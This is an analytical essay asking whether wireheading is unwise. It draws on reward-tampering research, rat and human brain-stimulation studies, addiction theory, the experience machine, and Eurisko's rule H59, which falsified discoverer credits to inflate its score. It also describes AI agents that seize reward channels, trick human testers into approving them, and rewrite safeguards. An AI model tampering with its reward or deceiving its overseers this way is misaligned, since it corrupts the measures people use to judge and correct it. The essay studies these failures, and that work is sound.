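# Is wireheading a failure of wisdom in intelligent agents?

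## What wireheading is, and what calling it unwise would mean

An agent wireheads when it takes control of the signal meant to measure its success and raises that signal directly instead of succeeding at its task. The term comes from experiments in which rats could send current through electrodes in their own brains, but most people who use it now are writing about artificial agents and whether more capable AI systems will wirehead.

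For example, suppose an employer who wants healthier staff gives them step counters and pays a small bonus for each day a counter records ten thousand steps. One employee ties her counter to the arm of a metronome, which runs up the count while she sits at her desk, and she collects the bonus without walking.

Whether that was a mistake depends partly on why she joined the scheme. If she joined because her doctor had frightened her, she has cheated herself, but if she wanted the money and runs no risk of discovery, it is hard to say what she got wrong. The step counter worked normally in either case. AI safety researchers disagree about artificial agents in much the same way. Some treat wireheading as a fault, others prove that an ideal reward maximiser would do it, and a few expect a more mature mind to recognise it as a mistake.

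### The signal and what it stands for

Most of the technical work concerns reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent acts, receives a number in return, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. That number is the *reward signal*, the agent's measure of how well it is doing. The *reward channel* is everything, physical and computational, between the events someone wants judged and the number the agent receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, list its usual parts: a program that turns information about the world into a number, a mechanism that feeds sensor readings into this program, and sometimes a way for users to update the program later. An agent can interfere with any of these parts. They also distinguish two numbers that the standard mathematics treats as one. The observed reward is what the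 agent gets, and the intended reward is what it would get if the number accurately tracked the task.

A *utility function*, unlike a reward signal, is a rule that the agent applies itself. It scores states of the world, or histories of observations, by how much the agent prefers them, and the agent uses it to compare the futures its actions might bring about. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that agents which are not reinforcement learners have no reward signal, so they have no exact counterpart to the rat's electrode. They may still go wrong in a similar way. If the utility function scores only observations, the agent values a convincing fake as much as the real thing.

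*Wireheading* means raising the reward signal by interfering with the measurement or delivery of reward, without achieving what the signal stands for. *Reward hacking* is the wider class of behaviour that scores well without doing what the designers wanted, whether or not it involves such interference. An employee who shuffles on the spot in front of the television until the counter reaches ten thousand has hacked the scheme's reward. She has not wireheaded, because her steps are real and the counter has recorded them correctly, and the problem is what the employer chose to reward.

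Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, draw the line in the same place and class wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. Their formal version starts from an agent that never sees the true state of the world, $s$, only an observation $o$. The reward it receives, $\tilde R(o)$, depends on the observation; the reward its designers intend, $R^*(s)$, depends on the state. Suppose an action $a$ brings the world into a new state $s'$. The action counts as task-focused if

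$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s'),$$

where $O$ gives the probability of each observation. In words: for anyone who knows the new state, learning which action led there adds nothing about what the sensor will show. An agent wireheads when it picks an action for which the equation fails and exploits the gap. Walking changes the step count by changing how far the employee has walked. The metronome changes the count and leaves the distance at zero.

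Both kinds of behaviour appear in a small experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026). Metoyer trained agents in a simple grid maze, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and earns extra reward whenever it relieves one of three artificial "needs". Metoyer calls it "farming" when an agent keeps dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieves a need. An agent that presses a special button that sets all the needs to zero is wireheading.

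The equation above requires someone to decide in advance which part of the world is the state and which part is the measurement. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong tried to do without that decision. Under his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards some implicit goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and the channel no longer measures the goal as a result. His test case is an AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its own reward counter, threatens the people who enter the reward, or builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a terrible outcome, but Armstrong doubts that it is wireheading, because the agent has acted on the same scale as the goal and has actually raised the pressure.

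The definition depends on the word "narrow", and narrowness is a matter of degree. If the domes grew until they merged into a single dome around the planet, the agent would at some point have stopped wireheading. Armstrong accepts this and says that no definition will be perfectly sharp. One reader objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes, so the awkward middle cases may never arise.

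Another reader of Armstrong's post asked why the distinction matters if the cure in both cases is a reward that matches the real goal. Africa and Ting have a good answer. A better rule about what to pay for would stop the shuffling in front of the television, but not the use of the metronome, which defeats any rule that relies on the counter. To prevent that, the employer has to put the counter out of the employee's reach. The equivalent for an AI system is an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

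Papers differ in how they use these terms. Everitt and colleagues prefer "reward tampering". *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses either name for direct manipulation of the reward channel and treats it as a separate topic from reward hacking.

### Broken, rational or unwise

Someone who sees an agent wireheading might conclude that it has malfunctioned, that it has rationally achieved its goal, or that it is unwise.

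"Malfunction" can mean that a system departs from how its builders made it to operate, as when a sensor sticks, or that it runs exactly as built but doesn't do what its builders hoped. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often the second kind, in which the agent optimises its objective just as specified and so exposes a mismatch between the specification and the intent. The word is more useful if it covers only faults in the mechanism, since otherwise every disappointment counts as a malfunction. Even then, the fault may be in the agent's environment rather than in the agent. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score without itself malfunctioning.

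The claim that wireheading is rational relies on a thin notion, *instrumental rationality*, which means choosing effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. An instrumentally rational agent whose end is a large reward signal will seize the reward channel if doing so yields a larger signal than working does. Africa and Ting prove a version of this. They assume that wireheading is available in every state and always gives the maximum reward, while honest work always gives less. It follows that the best policy is to wirehead at every step.

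Those assumptions can fail, and then an agent can wirehead and do badly even by its own reward. Metoyer's maze was built around such a case. Each of the three needs is a number $h_k$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and the agent's total "drive" is the sum of their squares:

$$D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2 = 0.75 \text{ at the start.}$$

At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in drive, $D_t - D_{t+1}$. When these rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The agent therefore cannot get more than 0.75 in total from reductions in drive, however often it presses the reset button. Reaching the goal adds a further reward, which is close to 1 for a quick solution. Metoyer checked 200 maze layouts and found in each a route to the goal with a total reward above 0.75. Under the best policy, the agent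 presses the button once or twice and still finishes the task.

The trained agents did not do this. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs learned to solve the maze; with it, 2 of 80 did. The calculation was made after the experiments and describes an agent that sees the whole maze, whereas the trained agents saw only a small window around themselves. Their behaviour stayed close to a random choice among the available moves, so calling it "wireheading" may credit them with a little more purpose than they showed. Still, a standard learning algorithm ran as written and produced agents that were poor at getting what it trained them to get. It would be wrong to say that they malfunctioned or to call them rational.

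Researchers who write about wireheading seldom call the agent unwise, so readers mostly have to infer this criticism from arguments that use other terms. "Unwise" also has at least three meanings, and an agent can be unwise in one sense but not in another.

### Three senses of wisdom

In the most modest sense, wisdom is prudence about one's own ends over time. The organisers of an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy defined it similarly, as thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. The employee with the worried doctor is imprudent in this sense because she wanted to get fitter, has arranged things so that she won't, and will probably regret it.

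Regret is a less reliable test than it seems, because wireheading may change the agent's preferences. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) says that wisdom is needed for "transformative" choices, which change the chooser's preferences so that present and future values clash. Commenters on Armstrong's *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019) debated one such case, heroin addiction. One argued that an addict simply gets what he wants, and that only an outsider who disapproves of the want would call it wireheading. Armstrong replied that addicts can at other times prefer not to have heroin, and that he himself, a minor news addict, had done things he knew before, during and after that he didn't want to do. His reply works for people because they have several competing goals, but a program whose only goal is its reward signal has no other goal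 that would give it a reason to object.

Wisdom can also mean monitoring one's own reasoning well, and Johnson and colleagues develop this sense for machines. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot settle because, for instance, the values at stake share no common scale or the situation lies far outside anyone's experience. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself. Many are rules of thumb, and others are stories about how a situation is likely to unfold. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. They are used to find the information a rule of thumb needs, to choose between rules that give conflicting advice, and to check the result as a safeguard against nonsensical outcomes. Johnson and colleagues call this check outcome monitoring, or "sanity checking". In their example, a mother named Willa usually tells her quarrelling children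 to compromise, but she would question that advice if one child was taking advantage of the other.

In the paper's safety section, Johnson and colleagues discuss the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that converts the Earth into paperclips and kills everyone in its way. They argue that specifying a goal is an intractable problem, and that people rely on common sense to fill in what a specification leaves unstated. They do not discuss wireheading in that section, so applying the sanity check to it is an inference from their argument. The inference is natural because a count of ten thousand steps on a day spent at a desk is clearly a nonsensical outcome.

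The inference is weak for an agent whose only idea of a good outcome is a high reward signal. A sanity check compares an outcome with some idea of a sensible one, so for this agent a signal stuck at its maximum passes. Monitoring of this kind can help an agent return to an aim besides the signal that it has neglected, but it is much less clear that monitoring can give an agent such an aim.

In the most demanding sense, wisdom means choosing good ends. Some writers on AI safety use "intelligence" for the ability to achieve goals and "wisdom" for having good ones, including both *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and the intermediate goals that serve them. An agent whose final goal is its own reward signal is unwise in this sense, however carefully it plans. The standard comes from outside the agent, either from human values or from some objective truth about what is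 good, so an agent can be unwise without making any mistake in its reasoning. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone will not give an agent good goals.

Some psychologists include good ends in wisdom as well as monitoring. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Johnson and colleagues say that metacognition is central to wisdom but not all of it, since most psychological models also include concern for others and for the common good. They suggest this may be because looking after the common good is often the most effective policy, even for selfish people, when people deal with each other repeatedly or have reputations to protect. That is plausible for humans, but it assumes an agent who needs other people's goodwill. An agent with secure control of its own reward channel may not need it.

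### Four questions for a case of wireheading

Choosing between these verdicts in a particular case requires facts about the system, starting with whether it did what its design makes it do. If it did, the agent did not malfunction, however bad the outcome. For a system that learns, the design is the training procedure and the reward, which may produce behaviour quite different from what its designers pictured.

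Armstrong argues that wireheading exists only relative to some desired goal, so behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is wireheading. In his example, an AI receives reward whenever a human tester presses a button to approve of its conduct, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the AI's owners want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the same software doing the same thing is carrying out its owners' wishes. If Armstrong is right, anyone who calls a behaviour wireheading has to specify whose goal it missed. That may be the goal of the designer, the user or the agent itself, or, for an animal, a goal attributed only to natural selection. Calling the behaviour imprudent is a narrower charge, because the missed goal must then be the agent's own.

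The charge of poor monitoring depends on whether the agent could represent the difference between the signal and what it stands for. A thermostat with a candle under it is not being foolish, because it cannot represent that difference. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes typical reward hacking as blind optimisation, in which the model is unaware that its behaviour departs from what people expect. It contrasts this with language models that recognise a constraint, break it and write a justification. Skill at tampering does not show whether a model has this awareness. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

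The agent must use the difference, not just represent it. The post *clarifying wireheading terminology* compares two designs. One scores a plan by how high the future reward signal will be, so it counts interference with the channel as a real gain. The other scores the plan by the values the agent holds now, so it rejects the interference. An agent of either design might fully understand what tampering is.

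The final question is whether more ability cures the failure or produces it. Everitt and colleagues ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. They wrote in 2021 that the agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and expected the problem to become more common as agents became more capable. Under the assumptions of Africa and Ting's proof, ability produces the failure, because a weak agent may never discover the wireheading action and a strong one will use nothing else. In Metoyer's maze, however, a better learner would still press the button once or twice and then open the door.

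## Rats and people who could stimulate their own brains

In 1953, at McGill University, the psychologist James Olds gave a rat a mild electric shock to the brain whenever it walked into one corner of a box. He had aimed the electrode at a region that controls sleep, and missed. The rat kept going back to the corner. Olds (1956) recalled that he first thought the rat was curious, but by the next day he could lead it to almost any spot in the box by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction.

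Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then let rats deliver the shocks themselves. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) reports the results. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press of a large lever sent current to the electrode, and for half an hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner compared how much of each period a rat spent pressing. With the electrode in the septal area, a group of cells near the middle of the brain, the rats kept pressing frequently while the current was on. At some other sites they did everything they could to avoid the current, and at many it made no difference.

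Popular accounts exaggerate how alike the rats were and how badly they fared. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021) quotes a rate of 1,920 presses an hour from the 1954 paper. But the first rat that Olds gave a lever pressed it about once every five seconds, or some 720 times an hour. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) compares sites across the brain and reports rates from about 200 presses an hour at the front of the forebrain to 7,000 at one point in the midbrain. Rats whose presses delivered no stimulation soon settled at five an hour or fewer.

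In Olds's experiments, one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and other basic drives, pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or the whole day. Olds thought that such animals had had enough. He tested another rat daily for eight months. According to The Next Web, no rat died in the original experiments. These findings conflict with *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, in which the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2014) writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death.

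The story that rats will starve themselves for brain stimulation has some basis. Olds starved one rat for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms and a brain shock halfway along one of them. The rat stopped at the halfway point every time and never reached the food. In another experiment, rats had to cross a grid that gave painful shocks to their feet. Olds found that well-fed rats endured far more pain to get brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food endured to get food. The Next Web describes a 1971 study in which rats chose stimulation to the point of starvation. In experiments of this kind, food and stimulation were typically available together for only a limited time each day, so rats that spent time on stimulation had less time to eat. The result is real, but it doesn't show that a rat with food available all day would starve.

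Olds also checked whether the rats were seeking the current or had just developed a compulsion in a small box. He had them run a maze with a stimulation pedal at the end. On the first run of the first day, they averaged over 100 seconds. On the first runs of the next three days, before they had received any stimulation that day, they took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds, so they remembered where the stimulation was and went to get it.

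The current seems to have worked through the circuits that ordinary rewards use. At some sites, hungry rats pressed the lever more than full ones. At one site, a castrated rat pressed for a weak current when Olds gave it testosterone and ignored a much stronger one when the testosterone ran out. If those circuits normally register that an animal has found food or a mate, the electrode interferes with a reward channel, and the lever-pressing fits the definition of wireheading quite closely. However, it was Olds, not the rat, who set up this interference by implanting the electrode and providing the lever.

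### The patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in the brains of patients with severe illnesses and gave some of them buttons to stimulate themselves. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) covers two patients and concludes that people will stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient, who had narcolepsy, used a button that stimulated his septal region to keep himself awake, and also described the feeling as sexual. The other most often pressed a button that irritated him. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing it to try to bring the memory back.

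Heath's best-known patient, "B-19", took part in a 1972 experiment meant to change his sexual orientation, though there is no evidence that it did. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and when the experimenters took the device away he pleaded to press it a few more times. Heath's accounts of his own results were unreliable, which is a reason to treat such reports with caution.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues published a case in 1986 of a woman with chronic pain who had an electrode in her thalamus and a stimulator that she controlled at home. She came to use it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and soon afterwards demanded it back.

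In his science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" for addicts who run current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Writers on AI later borrowed the word.

### Wanting and liking

Olds and others called the sites where rats would stimulate themselves "pleasure centres". The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that this term conflates two things that usually occur together but can occur separately. *Liking* is the pleasure of having something. *Wanting*, in their technical sense, is the pull of a reward, or a reminder of it, on behaviour, and it depends heavily on the chemical messenger dopamine.

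A rat can't report pleasure, so Berridge looks at its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine no longer wanted or sought food and would have starved without help, but their normal reactions to sugar on the tongue showed that they still liked it.

The electrode seems to do the opposite. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus at sites where the current made rats eat greedily. If the current made food more pleasant, the rats should have licked their lips more at sugar. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of dislike. Olds had already found that the sites where current increased eating were usually the ones that rats stimulated fastest. Together, these results suggest that some of the most frantic pressing came from wanting with little or no liking. They don't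 prove it, since a rat's reaction to sugar is an indirect measure of how the current itself feels. But the patient trying to recover his lost memory described being in much the same position.

Whether pressing the lever was a mistake depends partly on whether the rat enjoys it. A rat that goes hungry for intense pleasure at least gets something in return, and a hedonist (someone who holds that only pleasure is good in itself) might approve. If the rat enjoys nothing, it has given up its meal for a stronger urge to press. Berridge and Robinson give a similar account of drug addiction, in which repeated use sensitises the wanting system, so the craving grows while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks.

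A reward signal changes what an artificial agent does, which is closer to wanting than to liking. Yampolskiy warns against equating wireheading in machines with brain stimulation in rats and people, because he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. So there is little reason to think a wireheading program feels bliss.

### Why an addict might be unwise as well as ill

If addiction is only a disease of the wanting system, calling an addict unwise makes no more sense than calling someone with malaria unwise. People who criticise addicts usually have one of two other things in mind.

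An addict can be in conflict with himself. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire for a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has the same craving but no view about whether it should move him to act. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons.

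Frankfurt was writing about free will, so calling the unwilling addict imprudent goes beyond his argument. It seems reasonable to me when the addict helped to create his situation, but less so when he fights the craving as hard as anyone could. In both cases, we are judging him by his own ends. Portenoy's patient, who asked her family to take the stimulator away, was an unwilling addict in this sense, but rats give no sign of being unwilling.

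The other complaint is that an addict takes a small pleasure now and suffers a larger harm in ten years. This is imprudent even if no part of him objects today.

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy rejected both complaints, at least as general truths about addiction. In "A Theory of Rational Addiction" (1988), the two economists describe a consumer who knows exactly what the drug will do to him. His past use adds up to a stock $S$, which grows with current consumption $c$ and decays at a rate $\delta$:

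$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S.$$

A larger stock makes him worse off overall, through poor health for example, but it also makes the next dose more valuable to him. He chooses his consumption over his whole life to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma t}\, u(c, S, y)\, dt,$$

where $u$ is his satisfaction at each moment, $y$ is everything else he consumes, and $\sigma$ measures how heavily he discounts the future. If past use raises the value of the next dose by enough, his consumption feeds on itself and he becomes an addict. He has foreseen all this, and he still prefers this life to the alternatives open to him.

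The model predicts that smokers who learn that cigarettes will cost more next year will smoke less now, because smoking now would leave them with a more expensive habit. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2001 that smokers with inconsistent preferences would behave in the same way. Such a smoker cares about the future and plans to quit tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes he prefers to put it off again. The price evidence therefore shows that smokers look ahead, but not whether they carry out their plans.

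Requests for restraint are better evidence. In Becker and Murphy's model, a consumer already takes exactly as much of a drug as he thinks best, so he has no reason to ask anyone to lock it up. The model may describe some contented smokers, but it doesn't describe Portenoy's patient, who did ask for restraint.

### The experience machine

Suppose someone has no inner conflict, suffers no later harm and really enjoys the stimulation. Whether anything is still wrong depends on which ends are good. Philosophers usually approach this question through a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give a person any experience. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. He asks whether she should plug in for life, with her experiences arranged in advance.

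Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine confines them to a man-made reality, with no contact with anything deeper. If he is right, something besides experience matters, and hedonism is false. Some philosophers were not persuaded. The Next Web describes a 1975 paper whose author saw nothing objectionable in a "super-pleasure helmet" that simulates every meaningful experience.

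Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine, but they may refuse because it means giving up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by telling participants that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half did.

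Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether in a 2014 study. In his version of Nozick's original question, 84% of participants refused to plug in. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine. The stranger had most of his best experiences in the machine, and now had to choose one life or the other for good. When asked which would be best for the stranger, 55% picked the machine.

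These numbers weaken but don't reverse the inference from "most people refuse" to "experience isn't all that matters". In De Brigard's neutral case, 54% chose to leave the only life they remembered for one they knew nothing about, which attachment to the status quo can't explain. A fair reading is that many people value contact with reality but will give it up for enough in return. That doesn't show that everyone who would plug in lacks wisdom. The machine also simulates friendship and achievement, so it offers far more than Olds's lever, which delivers only a pulse of current.

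### Drugs, forged money and artificial agents

Yampolskiy argues that wireheading is common in human life. His examples include drugs, counterfeit money, cheating in exams, paid reviews and sex with contraception. In each, he says, people seek the reward directly and skip the productive behaviour it was supposed to encourage.

The examples have less in common than that suggests, because they differ in whose goal goes unmet. A successful forger can buy whatever he wants with his money, so he has cheated other people and not himself. A couple using contraception may be doing exactly what they intend, and they miss a goal only in the loose sense in which natural selection has goals. A student who copies an essay has cheated herself if she wanted to learn the subject, but only the university if she wanted the degree. Drug addiction is the clearest case in which people often defeat their own ends.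 Yampolskiy objects mainly to the harm to society, and he accepts that this objection would lose its force if machines made everyone rich.

Researchers have also tried to build an artificial addict. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from a model by the neuroscientist David Redish. A learning agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward each state $s$ will lead to. When it moves to a new state $s'$ and receives reward $R(s')$, it computes an error,

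$$\delta = \gamma\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s),$$

where $\delta$ now stands for the error and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. It raises its estimate if the error is positive and stops learning when the error reaches zero. Redish's proposal is that a drug such as cocaine produces a surge of dopamine that the brain reads as a positive error, however high the estimate already is. The estimate therefore keeps rising, and the addict values the drug more and more without its getting any better.

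Behzadan and colleagues trained agents on the video game Snake, in which a snake grows longer with each seed it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster, which shortens the game. They call an agent addicted if it pursues short-term reward in a way that lowers its long-term total. Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents for which the drug had no effect, and they ate slightly more drugs than seeds.

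The evidence for addiction is thin, however. The difference between drugs and seeds was not significant, and Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may just have got stuck on a mediocre strategy. They also calculate that addiction would be guaranteed on their board if $(k-1)/\gamma$ exceeded 60, where $k$ is the ratio of the drug's reward to a seed's. They say their strongest drug met this condition, but with their values of $k = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the left side is about 5.6. The agents also did not wirehead in the sense used here, because the game rewarded them for the drug exactly as its designers had programmed it to.

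Their definition does help show where the human analogy fails. An addicted snake is failing by its own standard, as a human addict often is. A person has many ends, such as health, work and the people she loves, and the drug displaces them. An ideal reward maximiser has only one end, so the signal has no others to displace, and it has no second-order desire to stop wanting reward. Frankfurt's wanton is therefore a closer human model for it than his unwilling addict.

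### The four questions applied to rats and people

The rats' brains were working normally, repeating whatever their reward circuits registered as good. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, rats also chose more consistently and accurately for stimulation than for food. So "malfunction" is the wrong word for a lever-pressing rat. It fits a human addict better if Berridge and Robinson are right that the drug changes the mechanism of wanting.

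A rat that leaves its food can be said to fail at what natural selection favours, or to act against its own interest in eating. Portenoy's patient plainly failed to meet her own goals. The charge of imprudence is therefore much stronger in her case, though her illness and the fact that other people had given her the device count against it.

Nothing in Olds's experiments suggests that a rat can tell the current apart from the good things its reward circuits evolved to track, but many people can make that distinction. Portenoy's patient also acted on it by handing over her stimulator, though she couldn't keep to that decision. She already knew what was wrong, so it isn't obvious that better monitoring would have helped her.

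The Next Web quotes a researcher from Olds's laboratory who wondered whether an "animal more intelligent than the rat" would behave as badly. The evidence from the human cases is mixed, because it took human intelligence both to ask the family for help and to tamper with the stimulator for a stronger current.

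## Eurisko's rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries

Eurisko was a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote raised its own score almost to the maximum by taking partial credit for discoveries that other rules had made. Olds had to implant an electrode before a rat could stimulate its own brain, but nobody did anything equivalent for Eurisko.

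Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that started with basic set theory and rediscovered prime numbers. AM relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "a good way to explore a concept is to find examples of it". According to the journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 62.5% of AM's new concepts were good at first, but the figure later fell below 10%. Lenat had written the rules for sets, and they worked poorly for the arithmetic AM had moved on to. He decided that such a program should look for new rules as well as new concepts.

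Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored each concept as a unit with labelled slots. One slot named the unit's creator, either a person or the rule that had produced it. Another held the unit's *worth*, a number from 0 to 1,000. When Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for Traveller, a war game about spaceships, the unit for energy guns began with a worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make these guns useless, and Eurisko gradually cut their worth to 100.

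Rules were units too, so a rule could examine, change or create other rules, and each rule had its own worth. Some very general rules hardly ever produced a useful result, and Lenat says their worths were low for that reason. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with higher worths.

Eurisko could catch bad rules. It once took a successful rule, H12, and loosened the quick test for whether the rule might be relevant by changing an "and" to an "or". The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. One of those that survived prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

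### How H59 reached 999

The rule called H59 soon had a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see why it was rated so highly, so he watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko judged rules by their results, and H59 now appeared to have contributed to all the best results. Lenat doesn't give the formula for crediting discoverers, but being listed as one must have raised a rule's worth for the trick to work.

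Johnson tells much the same story. In his version, the rule looked for the concepts with the highest worth, put its name in their creator slots, and did nothing else useful. A wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum, adds that being listed as a creator would cause Eurisko to use the rule more often. That fits Eurisko's preference for rules with a high worth, and more frequent use would have given H59 more chances to claim credit.

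If worth is the reward signal, the list of discoverers is part of the reward channel. H59 falsified a record that Eurisko used to calculate H59's worth, rather than writing 999 into its own worth slot, much as the employee used a metronome to falsify her step count. The result fits the definition of wireheading, although it is odd to call a single rule an agent. Eurisko generated H59 and the scoring system then favoured it, without H59 having any plan to become valuable.

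Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. In the end he put a small part of the code at a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system couldn't modify. Africa and Ting recommend the same kind of protection for language models.

Lenat reports a second fault that he thought even stranger. Eurisko produced a rule to the effect that all machine-made rules were terrible and that it should eliminate them. This rule was machine-made too, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete. It wasn't wireheading, since the rule gained no credit. But in both cases, nothing in the program had worked out what the rule would do before running it. Eurisko got rid of the second rule by luck, while H59 became harder to remove because it took credit for other rules' discoveries.

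Eurisko also found loopholes that Lenat was happy with. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left enough crew to carry on. With tricks like this, its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Most of its findings had little to do with real naval design, but Lenat accepted this because he had set out to win the tournament. H59 had also found a loophole, but in the measure Lenat relied on to find good rules, and Eurisko had no way to tell which loopholes he would welcome.

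Almost everything known about H59 comes from Lenat, whom Johnson interviewed for his article. A programmer known as White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the program had few eyewitnesses and that the papers about it avoided technical detail. The code stayed behind a password in a Stanford archive until after Lenat's death, and White_Flame found it in 2023. *EURISKO*, by another programmer, seveno4, gives instructions for running the code, so someone could check whether a rule like H59 appears again.

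### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treats H59 as an early example of the oldest problem in his field, how to build an AI that wants to be good to people and keeps wanting it as it rewrites itself. He thinks Lenat's seal worked for Eurisko and would probably work for any AI in its early stages, but not in the long run, because an AI that can rewrite all its own code will keep a restriction only if it sees a reason to. He compares this to a programmer replacing a fast sorting routine with a slow one, which the AI will change back as soon as it notices.

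He first argues against the claim that every mind must end up wireheading because whatever signals its success will become its real goal. One of his replies is that this argument has no stopping point. If a mind must come to value a counter of its successes above success, it should next come to value its belief that the counter is high, and then some sign of that belief. This is a good reply to that claim, but it is less reassuring about a system whose designers made the counter the goal, since such a system can stop at the counter.

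Yudkowsky's main reply is that an AI can regard its goal system as a tool for achieving its goals. Such an AI judges an imagined future by how far it fulfils the AI's current goals, so he writes that its reaction is "Uh oh" and not "Oh boy!" when it imagines a future in which the tool has broken and is reporting enormous success.

He describes an idealised goal system in words that translate easily into symbols. Suppose an AI has several final goals, which he calls "supergoals". Let $d_i$ be how much it cares about goal $i$, and $f_i(w)$ how fully a state of the world $w$ achieves that goal. The value of an action $a$ is then

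$$V(a) = \int P(w \mid a) \sum_i d_i\, f_i(w)\; dw,$$

where $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to $w$. The AI takes the action with the highest value. Intermediate goals, or subgoals, don't appear in the formula at all. A real AI needs them because it can't calculate every consequence of every action, but they are only a way to save effort, and their scores matter only if they help the AI choose well.

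The content of a goal is what the AI wants to happen, and its representation is the data in memory that makes the AI pursue it. A person who wants hamburgers because otherwise he would have fewer hamburgers is reasoning in a circle. But refusing a lobotomy because one values one's intelligence is not circular, even though the frontal lobes help to make that decision. Similarly, an AI can want the figures in its memory to be correct because correct figures help it achieve something outside its memory, and inflating them would not.

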